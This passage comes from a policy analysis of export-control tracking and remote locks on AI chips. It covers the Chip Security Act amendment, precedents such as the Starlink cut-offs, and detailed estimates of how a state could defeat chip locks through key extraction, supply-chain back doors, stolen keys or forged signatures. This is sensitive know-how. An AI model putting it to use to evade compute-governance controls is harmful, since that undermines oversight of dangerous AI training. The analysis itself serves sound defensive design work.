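| Kill switches and geofencing | Not mentioned | No instruction to require them |
| Waiver | None | Possible, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The original bill could have led to compulsory disablement. It would have required Commerce to study ways of changing how smuggled chips function, which could include making them stop working. If Commerce found a method appropriate, it would have had to require that method on exported chips within two years. The June amendment drops such methods from the study and makes any stronger mechanism optional.

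It also allows more time. If the Act became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to recommend mechanisms to Congress, until late September to propose a rule and until the end of December to put it into effect. The first study of stronger mechanisms would be due by the end of 2028, and Commerce could take until the end of 2030 to require them.

The amendment lists several acceptable ways to check for diversion:

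- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic assurances from a US-based company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it can account for all the chips
- timed pings from a landmark server
- other methods that Commerce finds convincing

Pings and inspections would protect against diversion to very different degrees. Pings could test a chip every day, while an inspector who came twice a year could miss an entire 100-day training run. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the word "periodic" in the March version, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. The June amendment has the same wording, so the objection applies to it too. But the Action Fund points out that inspections give a lawful data centre that stays off the internet a way to comply. Commerce could set different requirements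 for different regions and companies, so the level of protection would depend heavily on what it chose.

If Commerce chose pings for the 29,000 chips and the owner moved them from Malaysia to Shanghai, the chips would stop passing the check. The company responsible would have a reasonable time to find out whether the system was faulty, and then might have to report the failure to BIS. BIS could open an investigation and seek penalties under existing export law. This process would not interrupt the training run, although the company might lose the chance to buy more chips.

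According to the Action Fund, companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only if they found credible evidence of a problem. But the amendment would allow Commerce to verify locations itself and keep the kind of central record that CSET wants, listing every covered chip with its location and current user.

The Act would leave out many chips. It would place no requirements on chips in the United States, which has received most of the world's AI computing power since 2022. Commerce would check chips when a company exported them, re-exported them or transferred them within a foreign country, so foreign owners who kept chips they already had would apparently face no new duty. The amendment also doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips, which makes quick adoption easier but leaves most of the stronger designs, such as security blocks in the silicon, for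 a later law.

The waiver might also become important. It would allow Commerce to suspend the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burdened US competitiveness and foreign chips without such checks were available in sufficient volume. American companies would have a better case for a waiver as Huawei and other foreign makers sold more chips.

### Does the Act ban kill switches?

The June amendment includes a rule that its text may not be read as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing here means region locking). The leading US proposal therefore provides for reporting but not disablement.

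The June amendment is weaker than the Action Fund's claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. It prevents anyone from treating the Act as an order to require a kill switch, but doesn't explicitly bar Commerce from requiring one. It also preserves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws. The later studies would still cover ways to prevent unauthorised use, which a lock could do.

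The difference may not matter much in practice for several years. All the methods listed for the first requirement are ways to show that chips haven't been diverted. An official who tried to use the Act to impose a lock would face a strong argument that Congress meant to avoid one.

### Could Nvidia do what the Act asks?

Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview that Foster gave to MIT Technology Review in November. Foster said that in private technical discussions Nvidia's own representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they never put anything in writing.

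Foster's account of this conversation would be weak evidence on its own, because he is a sponsor of the bill and the only published source. But the Action Fund quotes an earlier public statement in which Nvidia called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that it would require customers to use such a system. Basic tracking is now hard to dismiss as infeasible.

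The association could still make the narrower point that a tool for cooperative customers with Nvidia's newest chips is easier to provide than one that reliably detects diversion by a dishonest owner anywhere in the world. The first version of the Act required only techniques that were feasible on the day of enactment. The June amendment keeps this limit and ties the requirement to whatever Commerce recommends after its study. Commerce could therefore begin with the chips and methods that already work.

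According to Newsroom America, Congressman Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go beyond tracking and require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. This would revive an idea that Foster's colleagues left out of the 2025 bill. Its effect on a hidden training run would depend on what "connect" means. If the check took place only when a chip joined the internet, an isolated cluster would avoid the check, and stopping it would require offline licensing.

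## What do earlier remote locks on valuable machines show?

No state has had its AI chips switched off remotely, so the closest evidence comes from other machines. In the war in Ukraine, somebody locked stolen harvesters from hundreds of miles away, and SpaceX cut off satellite terminals that Russian troops were using at the front. The suppliers of the world's most advanced chip factories have reportedly prepared to shut the factories down if China invades Taiwan.

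### Stolen harvesters

In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. They shipped some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the harvesters wouldn't start because somebody had locked them remotely. Fylyppov and Lister based this account, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, on one unnamed contact in Melitopol. DW reports that Väderstad, a Swedish company that made some of the stolen equipment, also described the machines as remotely locked.

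It is less clear who disabled the machines. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credits the dealer, Agrotek, but The Drive notes that the various reports didn't identify who did it, and that John Deere can control some of the machines' functions wirelessly.

The lock worked at first. According to the contact, the thieves then found consultants in Russia who tried to bypass it, and the thieves could still have made some money by selling the harvesters for parts. Neither CNN nor DW reported whether the consultants succeeded. Their work may have been easier because some American farmers were already using pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around the company's repair restrictions on machines they lawfully owned. A lock that frustrates lawful owners can create a market for workarounds that thieves can also use.

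A state with 29,000 locked AI chips would have far more reason to break the lock. At $30,000 each:

29,000 × $30,000 = $870 million

That is about 174 times the value of the farm machinery. Someone willing to spend a tenth of the machines' value on a bypass would have $500,000 for the harvesters and $87 million for the chips. The thieves also seem to have left the harvesters connected, since somebody tracked them by GPS to a village in Chechnya. A state hiding a cluster would disconnect it first. The harvesters are therefore good evidence that a remote lock can spoil an opportunistic theft, but weak evidence that it can spoil a planned one.

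### Cutting off Russia's Starlink terminals

SpaceX never officially sold Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Russia. Russian forces got terminals much as smugglers get AI chips, by importing them through third countries and registering them to front men (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). By the end of 2025, Russian forces were mounting the terminals on attack drones.

On 27 January 2026, a drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a Ukrainian passenger train and killed six people. The Insider's *No connection* reports that by 31 January, Starlink terminals in Ukraine lost their signal if they moved faster than 90 km/h, a limit aimed at drones, and that the defence minister announced a whitelist on 2 February. Soldiers could register their terminals through a battlefield computer system, and civilians could use a government website or public service centres. On 5 February, SpaceX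 cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine, according to OSW (2026), a Polish think tank.

The registration drive took only a few days, although Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals and only half had arrived through official channels. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, said the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time. In bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*, he adds that the only Ukrainian units that had trouble were those that hadn't registered. Beskrestnov had an interest in playing down problems, but the speed is still impressive. The change could happen this quickly because SpaceX made it in its own network. An authoriser could add a lock to AI chips already sold only if their owners installed new firmware.

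Beskrestnov also said Russian units had "lost all control". Russian military bloggers complained of chaos, while a Russian deputy defence minister denied any effect on drone operations. The battlefield figures are harder to interpret than either side suggests. Ukraine's general staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February. But the fall began three days before the cut-off, and the average for January and February was around 180 a day, so 1 February was probably just an unusually violent day. Ukrainian troops retook territory that week, more than 200 square kilometres by one count and 49 by a more cautious one, but Ukraine had also moved large forces into the area.

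The effect on long-range drones is clearer. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, had regularly posted videos of strikes far behind Ukrainian lines, but it stopped posting them after the start of February.

### How Russian forces responded

Some Russian units tried to get back onto the network by paying Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names. Ukrainian officials said that people in Russia were also blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. In response, Ukrainian hackers set up a fake registration service and said it had collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in fees.

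The same trick would work against a digital licence, but a small number of successes would be worth much less. Two hundred terminals can put 200 positions back online. Two hundred chips would need decades for the forbidden training run:

2.9 million chip-days ÷ 200 chips = 14,500 days ≈ 40 years

An authoriser could therefore tolerate a few false applications. The serious danger would be one convincing company obtaining licences for a whole cluster.

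Other Russian units used worse substitutes. On 9 February, four days after the cut-off, Beskrestnov said that Russia had begun mass deliveries of its own terminals to the front. Soldiers complained that the dishes for Yamal, a Russian satellite service, were huge and expensive, and lost their signal in wind or snow. To set one up, the user had to look up a code on the internet. Some troops went back to radios and field telephones. Ukrainians estimated that Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its chains of command.

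Russia was also launching a closer substitute, a satellite network called Rassvet. On 6 November, nine months after the cut-off, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026) reported that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, the network was already in military use. A month later, Ukrainian intelligence said it had found Rassvet equipment in a Molniya attack drone (Defense Express, *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations*). Ukrainian soldiers had noticed drones of that type disappear after the February cut-off. By 4 December, Russia had put a third batch of Rassvet satellites into orbit (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit*).

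Rassvet is still a poor replacement for Starlink. In *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground*, Gutterman describes faulty satellites and a shortage of ground terminals that could keep Russia waiting for years. Nine months is probably too short to build such a network from nothing, so Russia must have already started work on it. This suggests that an AI chip cut-off would delay a state with no alternative supplier for longer than one that already produces its own chips.

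### The same kind of limit, used on Ukraine

The speed limit introduced against Russian drones didn't at first stop Ukraine's own, because Ukrainian terminals could use Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink. But Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 Ukrainian drones began losing their connections above 160 km/h, and several operations failed. The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day, then rose again.

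The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) attributes the decision to someone in the White House, citing three unnamed officials, two of them American. At the time, the Trump administration was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official said the president had made no such request. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said any limits were up to the US military or the president, because the government owned and controlled Starshield.

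The cap lasted ten days. *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026) reports that it returned nearly three weeks later. SpaceX denied this, saying "there has been no change" (Altman, 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). But two soldiers said the cap was still in place in mid-November (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). The cap limited some of Ukraine's most-used drones to half their previous speed.

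Ukraine had no quick way around the limit. Its officials phoned Washington for an explanation and appealed publicly to the US government and SpaceX. Ukraine is also developing its own satellites, though officials acknowledge that these won't come close to replacing SpaceX's.

By then, the power to use the switch had shifted more than once. The Insider says that Musk personally ordered a Starlink shutdown during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022, fearing a Russian nuclear response. In February 2026, SpaceX acted with the Ukrainian government, and in October the White House reportedly made the decision. A buyer who trusted the first holder of the switch had no guarantee about the next one, or about which dispute they would use it in.

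The speed cap also works more like a usage limit on a chip than a kill switch. A terminal at a command post kept working while one on a fast drone lost its signal. The restriction was easy to apply because the network can measure how fast a terminal is moving. No equally simple measurement on an AI chip distinguishes a forbidden training run from other work.

### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

The reported switch on Taiwan's chip-making machines has never been used. Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported in May 2024, citing anonymous sources, that ASML, which makes the machines, and TSMC, which runs them, could disable them if China invaded. According to the same report in the Bangkok Post, ASML reassured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely. The report is evidence that officials wanted such a switch and that ASML said it had one, but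 it doesn't show how the switch works or whether an invader could undo it.

Chipmaking machines in Taiwan might stop running during a Chinese invasion even without a remote lock. Evertiq's *ASML* notes that each extreme ultraviolet machine costs more than €200 million and needs many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay in Taiwan during an invasion. China could therefore capture the factory and still be unable to run it.

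AI chips need much less attention. In the fleet of 1,056 GPUs mentioned earlier, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a 100-day run on 29,000 chips would lose:

29,000 × 0.0045 × 100 ÷ 365 ≈ 36 chips

Even at ten times that rate, the owner would lose only about 360, or 1.2% of the cluster, and a state could replace them with spares. Withdrawing the manufacturer's engineers would therefore do little to stop a forbidden run, even if it would work well against a chip factory.

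### Where the lock sits

The Russian troops had the disabled Starlink terminals in their possession, just as the thieves in Chechnya had the harvesters. But taking a terminal apart couldn't restore the service, because SpaceX had cut it off at the other end. A harvester or an AI chip, by contrast, contains nearly everything it needs to work.

| Machine | What it needs from the supplier to keep working | What its holder would have to do after a cut-off |
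|---|---|---|
| Harvester | Nothing, apart from occasional parts | Bypass a lock inside the machine |
| Starlink terminal | A constant satellite connection | Register under a false name or find another network |
| Extreme ultraviolet machine | Specialist technicians | Replace the technicians and undo any lock |
| AI chip with a digital licence | A new licence every few days | Obtain licences by deception or bypass the lock |

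A digital licence makes a chip artificially dependent on an authoriser. While the licence check holds, the chip depends on the authoriser almost as much as a Starlink terminal depends on SpaceX, but an owner who gets past the check can run the chip for years without anyone's permission. The harvester is therefore a closer comparison than the Starlink cut-off, even though the cut-off involved an army.

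Renting out computing power is closer to the Starlink case, because the customer never has the chip. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have argued at CNAS that the United States should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them. The owner of a rented cluster can cut off a customer without a lock in the chip, but renting does nothing about chips a state already has.

Customers have had less reason to break the chip industry's own feature locks than a state would have to break a lock on its AI chips. A customer who couldn't get past Intel On Demand or Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining still had a useful product, whereas a state whose AI chips had all stopped would have nothing to lose by trying to restart them.

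Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, because making tampering impossible is too high a standard. This approach requires an inspector who can visit and a government that cares about being caught. None of these locks tested it, because nobody could inspect a harvester on a farm near Grozny or a terminal in a Russian trench.

The number of machines also matters. Petrie is most concerned about attacks that an owner could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. If bypassing a lock took one technician a day per machine, unlocking the 27 stolen farm machines would take less than a month. Unlocking the 29,000 chips would take one technician 79 years, or a team of 100 about 290 days, nearly three times as long as the training run. But if the bypass worked through software alone, the whole cluster could be running again almost as soon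 as the first chip.

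## Could a well-resourced state defeat the lock?

An attacker might be able to unlock a whole cluster at once or might have to unlock each chip separately, depending on the lock's design and the attacker's money, equipment and fear of getting caught. Nobody has yet built an AI chip with such a lock, so the evidence comes from related hardware and the designers' own analyses.

### Three kinds of attacker

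Ansari sorts attackers into companies, well-funded groups outside government, and states. A company trying to avoid licence costs or reporting duties would mostly look for mistakes in the firmware or the licence check. It would also need to keep this secret, so Petrie and Aarne expect it to involve only a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers, though dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Ansari thinks signed firmware and a properly enforced secure boot can in principle stop such attackers.

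The main opponent in Petrie's analysis of embedded security blocks is a covert group with about $1 billion and expertise in hardware. It wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips without anyone noticing. It could buy laboratory equipment and attack the chips physically as well as through their firmware.

A state may already have laboratories that can take a chip apart and modify its circuits. It may also have people inside the companies that design and make chips, and it may know of encryption weaknesses that it has kept secret. Petrie and Aarne think a state that was hiding a treaty violation might assign hundreds of people to defeating the lock, and one that had openly abandoned the treaty might assign thousands.

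| Design | Attacker it should resist | What its designers concede |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing in firmware | A company | A skilled physical attack on one weak point could defeat it |
| Embedded security blocks | A covert group with $1 billion; a state is the "ambitious" case | The authoriser's keys need separate protection |
| FlexHEG enclosure | A state | Early versions may have to compromise on security |
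| Tamper-evident seals | A state that wants to avoid detection | Seals alone don't stop anyone from using the chip |

Today's chips belong near the top of the table. According to Ansari, the RAND team found that the H100's security features don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack. Nvidia designed those features for cloud customers who share a machine and want to keep their data private from one another and from the cloud company.

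### Attacks that get cheaper with every chip

The attacks fall into a few broad classes. For a 29,000-chip training run, the important difference between them is the cost of defeating the lock on each additional chip.

| Class of attack | What the attacker gains | Cost of each additional chip |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a chip's private key | False statements about the chip's identity, firmware or location | High if every chip needs laboratory work |
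| Interfering with the chip's circuits | A chip that runs without a licence | High |
| Exploiting a mistake in the firmware or licence check | The same | Almost nothing |
| Compromising the design or manufacture | A hidden way past the lock | Almost nothing |
| Stealing the authoriser's keys | Genuine licences | Almost nothing |
| Breaking the signature scheme | Forged licences | Almost nothing |

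Key extraction can go from an expensive attack to a cheap one. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two practical attacks disclosed in 2025 that extract secrets from commercial secure processors when the attacker has physical access to the server's memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that uses software alone to obtain the root secret behind the attestation keys of the first AMD server chips to support a feature called SEV-SNP.

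Both results weaken the case for relying on attestation when a chip's owner is hostile, because the owner could use a stolen key to report approved firmware or a false location. Neither result involved a licensing lock, and neither would by itself make an unlicensed chip run. *TEE Anchor* points out that physical attacks are much harder in a guarded data centre. That reassures a cloud company's customers, but guards would not stop the owner of the 29,000 chips, because they would work for that owner.

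### Do thousands of blocks favour the defender?

Computer security usually favours attackers, who need to find only one mistake while the defender has to prevent them all. Petrie argues that embedded security blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to get past thousands of blocks without breaking the chip, while the defender needs only some of them to survive.

The advantage can be enormous for attacks that deal with blocks one at a time. Imagine an attacker who can disable a block without damaging the circuits around it 99.9% of the time. With 10,000 blocks, the chance of getting through a whole chip is:

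0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005, or about one chip in 22,000

The attacker would ruin more than 600 million chips to get 29,000 working ones. But that number depends heavily on the attacker's skill. With a 99.99% success rate per block, 37% of chips would survive, and the attacker would need about 79,000 chips.

Petrie also says in one place that the attacker must defeat every block and in another that defeating a majority would be enough. If defeating 5,000 blocks were enough, the less skilled attacker would succeed with about one chip in 150 and would still need more than 4 million chips.

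The alterations would also take a long time. Altering 10,000 blocks on each of 29,000 chips means 290 million alterations. At one minute each, about 2,000 machines would have to work around the clock for 100 days. The transistors in modern AI chips are also too small for most common circuit-editing tools to work on. Petrie would place the security transistors right beside the ones that do useful work, so that a slightly misplaced cut would destroy both.

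Ansari agrees that states could edit circuits or probe them in the laboratory, but considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips. But Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that resisting measurement and electrical interference takes extra circuitry, which Petrie's figure may leave out. There seems to be room for it, since blocks four times as large would still take up only about 2% of an H100's transistors. Petrie's main block also holds no secret that an attacker could steal by measuring its power use, although electrical interference could still make a check go wrong.

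The more serious objection is that the blocks aren't fully independent. They share a manufacturer and an authoriser, and blocks of the same type share any flaw in the circuit design. An attacker who found such a flaw could exploit it instead of making 10,000 alterations, and the calculation above would no longer apply.

Mixing different types of block restores part of the advantage. If four types each had a one-in-ten chance of a fatal mistake, and the mistakes were independent, all four would fail together once in 10,000 cases. But the same engineers might repeat a mistake across types. An attacker might also find a route through the chip that no block controls, so Petrie wants auditors to check that every route passes through several blocks.

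### Stolen keys

If a state stole the authoriser's private key, the damage would be hard to undo. Petrie hard-wires the matching public key into each block so that nobody can set it wrongly after manufacture. This also prevents anyone from replacing it after a theft, so the stolen key would keep working for as long as the chip did.

Petrie would require several signatures on each licence and keep the private keys in certified hardware modules. Suppose a licence needs three of five possible signatures, and each key has a 5% chance of being stolen during the chips' working life. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing three or more keys is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. The system would also keep working if two keys were destroyed. But the thefts may not be independent, because all five parties could store their keys in the same model of hardware module. An intelligence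 agency that could break into one might well be able to break into three.

The manufacturer could also give different batches of chips different keys, so that one stolen key doesn't unlock them all. The batches would have to be small, because a single key for 100,000 chips would unlock three times as many as the forbidden training run needs. With 10,000 chips to a batch, the developer would need three stolen keys and nearly all the chips from three batches. Small batches are awkward for the manufacturer because a hard-wired key is part of the pattern printed on the chip. Changing it means making at least one new mask, the stencil for a layer of the circuit.

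### Back doors added before the sale

Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat by compromising the supply chain than by attacking chips in a laboratory. A single change during design or manufacturing could give every chip in a production run a hidden way past the lock.

A treaty that gives its members a part in designing the lock could make it easier to defeat. Petrie and Aarne worry that a state might steer the project towards an enclosure with a weakness that only its own laboratories knew how to exploit. They want the design to be open so that every member can audit it. An open design doesn't show what the factory made, so Petrie would also have inspectors take finished chips apart and compare them with the plans.

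If the change were in every chip, one chip would be enough to reveal it. If someone had altered only 29,000 chips in a production run of a million, inspectors would need a larger sample. The chance of missing all of the altered chips in a sample of 102 is:

(1 − 0.029)¹⁰² ≈ 5%

At $30,000 each, those 102 chips would cost about $3 million, which a treaty organisation could afford. Recognising the change would be harder. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and O'Gara and colleagues note that a modern chip's complexity makes it hard to attack but also a good place to hide a malicious circuit.

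Attackers can also divert chips before they get a lock. This is mainly a problem when another company adds the locking device after the chip is made. Petrie and Aarne think diversion would be much harder if the guarantee processor were part of the main chip, because the factory would make both at once.

### Protective enclosures

An enclosure is meant to keep the attacker's tools away from the chip. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection. A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one erases keys or disables the chip when someone breaks in. A tamper-resistant one costs too much for some attackers to break, and a tamper-proof one is beyond the means of every relevant attacker. The same enclosure could therefore count as tamper-proof if the relevant attackers are companies, but only as tamper-resistant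 if they include a state.

In a typical tamper-responsive design, fine conductors run through the walls of the enclosure, and a sensor detects the change in their electrical properties when someone cuts or drills the wall. Other sensors monitor for unusual temperatures, radiation or voltages, and a battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. If any sensor detects an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys. To stop a state from using the chip afterwards, the device also has to destroy something the chip can't work without, for example by sending a damaging voltage through critical circuits.

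*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* keeps this self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, but it could still go off by accident. If one chip in a thousand destroyed itself by mistake each year, the owner of 29,000 chips would lose 29 a year, worth about $870,000.

AI chips are hard to seal because they give off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger one has to let air or liquid through the wall, and every opening is a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path to the chip, or keeping the cooling liquid in a closed loop so that only heat crosses the wall.

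Sealing a whole rack would be quicker, but one break-in would then free every chip inside. To protect each chip as well as sealing it individually would, the enclosure for a 72-chip rack would have to cost 72 times as much to defeat. Repairs are also a problem, because nobody should open the sealed enclosure. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year mentioned earlier, more than a quarter of such racks would have at least one failed chip within a year. A few spare chips in each rack would cover this if the rack's network could work around the broken ones.

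The usual benchmark for enclosures is FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices certified to the highest of the standard's four levels. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. The manufacturers publish few details of their defences, so outsiders have difficulty judging them.

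O'Gara and colleagues say the FIPS standard would need extensions for side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as power use, and for the special demands of high-performance hardware. A FIPS certificate applies to a cryptographic module, so it wouldn't show that the licence check controlled the AI chip next to it. It also doesn't include an estimate of how much a state would have to spend to break in. Existing defences mostly come from smartcards and other low-power devices, and nobody has tested them extensively on chips that draw hundreds of watts.

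Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a design meant to withstand states but reports no test showing that it would. Tamper-proof hardware is also wanted for other purposes. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what AI security most needed, and a tamper-proof module to protect AI models from theft ranked eighth in importance. Work on that module could also help with chip locks, although the module's owner would want it to work, while a chip's owner might try to defeat the lock.

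### What a bypass would cost

An attacker pays a fixed cost to find a method and then a further cost to use it on each chip:

total cost = fixed cost + (cost per chip × number of chips)

Nobody has published a reliable figure for either cost. For illustration, take a cost of $10,000 per chip and a fixed cost of $100 million for research and equipment:

$100 million + ($10,000 × 29,000) = $390 million

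That is 45% of the $870 million that the chips would cost at $30,000 each. The total depends heavily on the cost per chip:

| Cost per chip | Total for 29,000 chips | Share of the chips' price |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $100 million | 12% |
| $1,000 | $129 million | 15% |
| $10,000 | $390 million | 45% |
| $100,000 | $3 billion | 345% |

If the attacker could buy unlocked chips at the same price, it would do better to buy them once the bypass cost more than about $26,500 per chip. A state under an export ban might not have that option. It would then compare the cost of the bypass with the value of a frontier model, and might consider even $3 billion well worth paying.

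The covert group has less money to spend on defeating the lock. If its $1 billion also had to pay for the chips, $130 million would remain, and the fixed cost would reduce that to $30 million, or about $1,000 per chip. A lock that costs $10,000 per chip to defeat would therefore stop this group, even though a state could easily afford to defeat it.

Raising the fixed cost of defeating the lock does less to deter a large attacker. A fixed cost of $100 million comes to about $3,400 per chip when spread over the chips in the forbidden run, but only $100 per chip for a country with a million locked chips. Designers should therefore try to remove every method of unlocking a whole fleet at once, even if the remaining methods are each quite cheap.

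The cost per chip is also likely to fall with practice. If it started at $10,000 and dropped by 20% every time the number of unlocked chips doubled, the last of the 29,000 would cost about $370 and the average would be about $540. Unlocking all of them would cost roughly $16 million plus the fixed cost. O'Gara and colleagues add that the microscopes and ion beams used to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper.

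Chipmakers can push the cost back up by changing their designs. Nvidia and its competitors release new generations every couple of years, and if each one fixes the known weaknesses, attackers have to pay much of the fixed cost again. Using several different locks within one generation would have a similar effect. Neither measure would re-lock chips that an attacker had already unlocked.

Petrie and Aarne would accept a lock that can be broken, provided it makes cheating not worthwhile for most attackers in most circumstances. That standard is sensible for export controls, where the opponents are mainly smugglers and companies. It is much less reassuring for a ban on dangerous training runs, which a single determined state could defeat.

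### When evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari would settle for detecting tampering by states rather than preventing it, as is done in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors could rely on seals, cameras and a register of where each chip should be. Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident enclosures would be quicker to build, since they probably wouldn't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism.

Inspectors would only have to check a random sample of the chips. If a country had a million sealed chips and had broken into 29,000 of them, a sample of 102 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that had been broken into. If inspectors recognised only half of the broken seals, they would need a sample of about 205 to have the same chance of detecting one. Some older seals can apparently be defeated without leaving a trace, but doing that to thousands of chips under camera surveillance would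 be far harder than doing it to one.

The inspectors also have to arrive before a training run ends. If they came on random days, four times a year on average, there would be about a one-in-three chance of no visit during a 100-day run. With 12 visits a year, the chance would be under 4%. A country could still refuse entry or hide the chips, though either would be a warning sign. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could also send frequent signals that its enclosure is intact, so that inspectors would know which chips to investigate.

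Tamper evidence seems good enough when the state wants to stay in the treaty and fears how the other members would respond if they caught it tampering. Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that made secret violations less attractive without perfect verification. However, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it was a member, which weakens the example.

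If a state no longer cares about getting caught, a broken seal reveals the training run to other governments but doesn't interrupt it. Remote disablement would need a lock that held for at least as long as the run mattered. If a state needed a year to defeat the lock, other governments would have that year to negotiate or prepare. Nobody has shown that any current design would hold that long.

### What if the signature scheme fails?

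All of these estimates assume an attacker can't forge the authoriser's signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards use different mathematics and aim to resist quantum computers.

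Petrie's main security block uses ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme that isn't one of the post-quantum standards. The announcement therefore doesn't show whether ECDSA is broken. If someone learned to forge ECDSA signatures, they could write licences for every ECDSA-based block on every chip at almost no additional cost.

Anthropic and OpenAI are responding by moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. A chip owner can't update a check that is built into the silicon. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). An AI chip that could check only ECDSA licences would be an example if ECDSA were broken.

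Putting the licence check in firmware solves only part of the problem. The manufacturer could update the check to use a different signature scheme, but the secure boot code that verifies the firmware is permanent. If the signature scheme used for secure boot were broken, an owner could sign firmware that has no lock. That scheme has to stay secure for a long time, because engineers choose it years before the chip goes on sale and the chip may then run for another five years.

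*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA also wants operators of national security systems to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another. This is awkward for a lock that must resist the chip's owner, because the owner could attack any mechanism that let the authoriser change the algorithm. That risk is a good reason to hard-wire the check.

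It would be safer to build in more than one scheme from the start and require valid licences under all of them. Petrie's mixture of blocks does roughly this. If ECDSA failed, the blocks that rely on it would accept forged licences, but blocks that use other methods would stay locked. Petrie presented these other blocks as additional designs for greater robustness, but leaving them out would be reckless after the December announcement.

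The replacements have larger signatures. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, a signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical ECDSA signature. With 10,000 blocks on each of 29,000 chips, one round of licences would grow from about 19 GB to 700 GB, which a courier could still carry on a portable drive.

The size of the checking circuit may be a bigger problem. If a post-quantum block needed 4 million transistors, a hundred times Petrie's estimate for ECDSA, the same 0.5% of the chip would hold only 100 blocks. An attacker who could disable each block with 99.9% reliability would succeed on about 90% of chips, instead of one in 22,000. Blocks that share a secret key with the authoriser are much smaller, and Petrie estimates that tens of thousands would fit in less than 1% of a chip. They don't depend on public-key mathematics, but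 they contain secrets that a state laboratory could try to extract.

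## Would the locks keep their hold as chips and training methods change?

Even a lock that no state could break would do little until most of the world's AI chips had one. That would take years, because locked chips would have to outnumber the unlocked ones already in use. Meanwhile, researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and Chinese companies make chips that an American lock wouldn't cover.

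### How long would it take?

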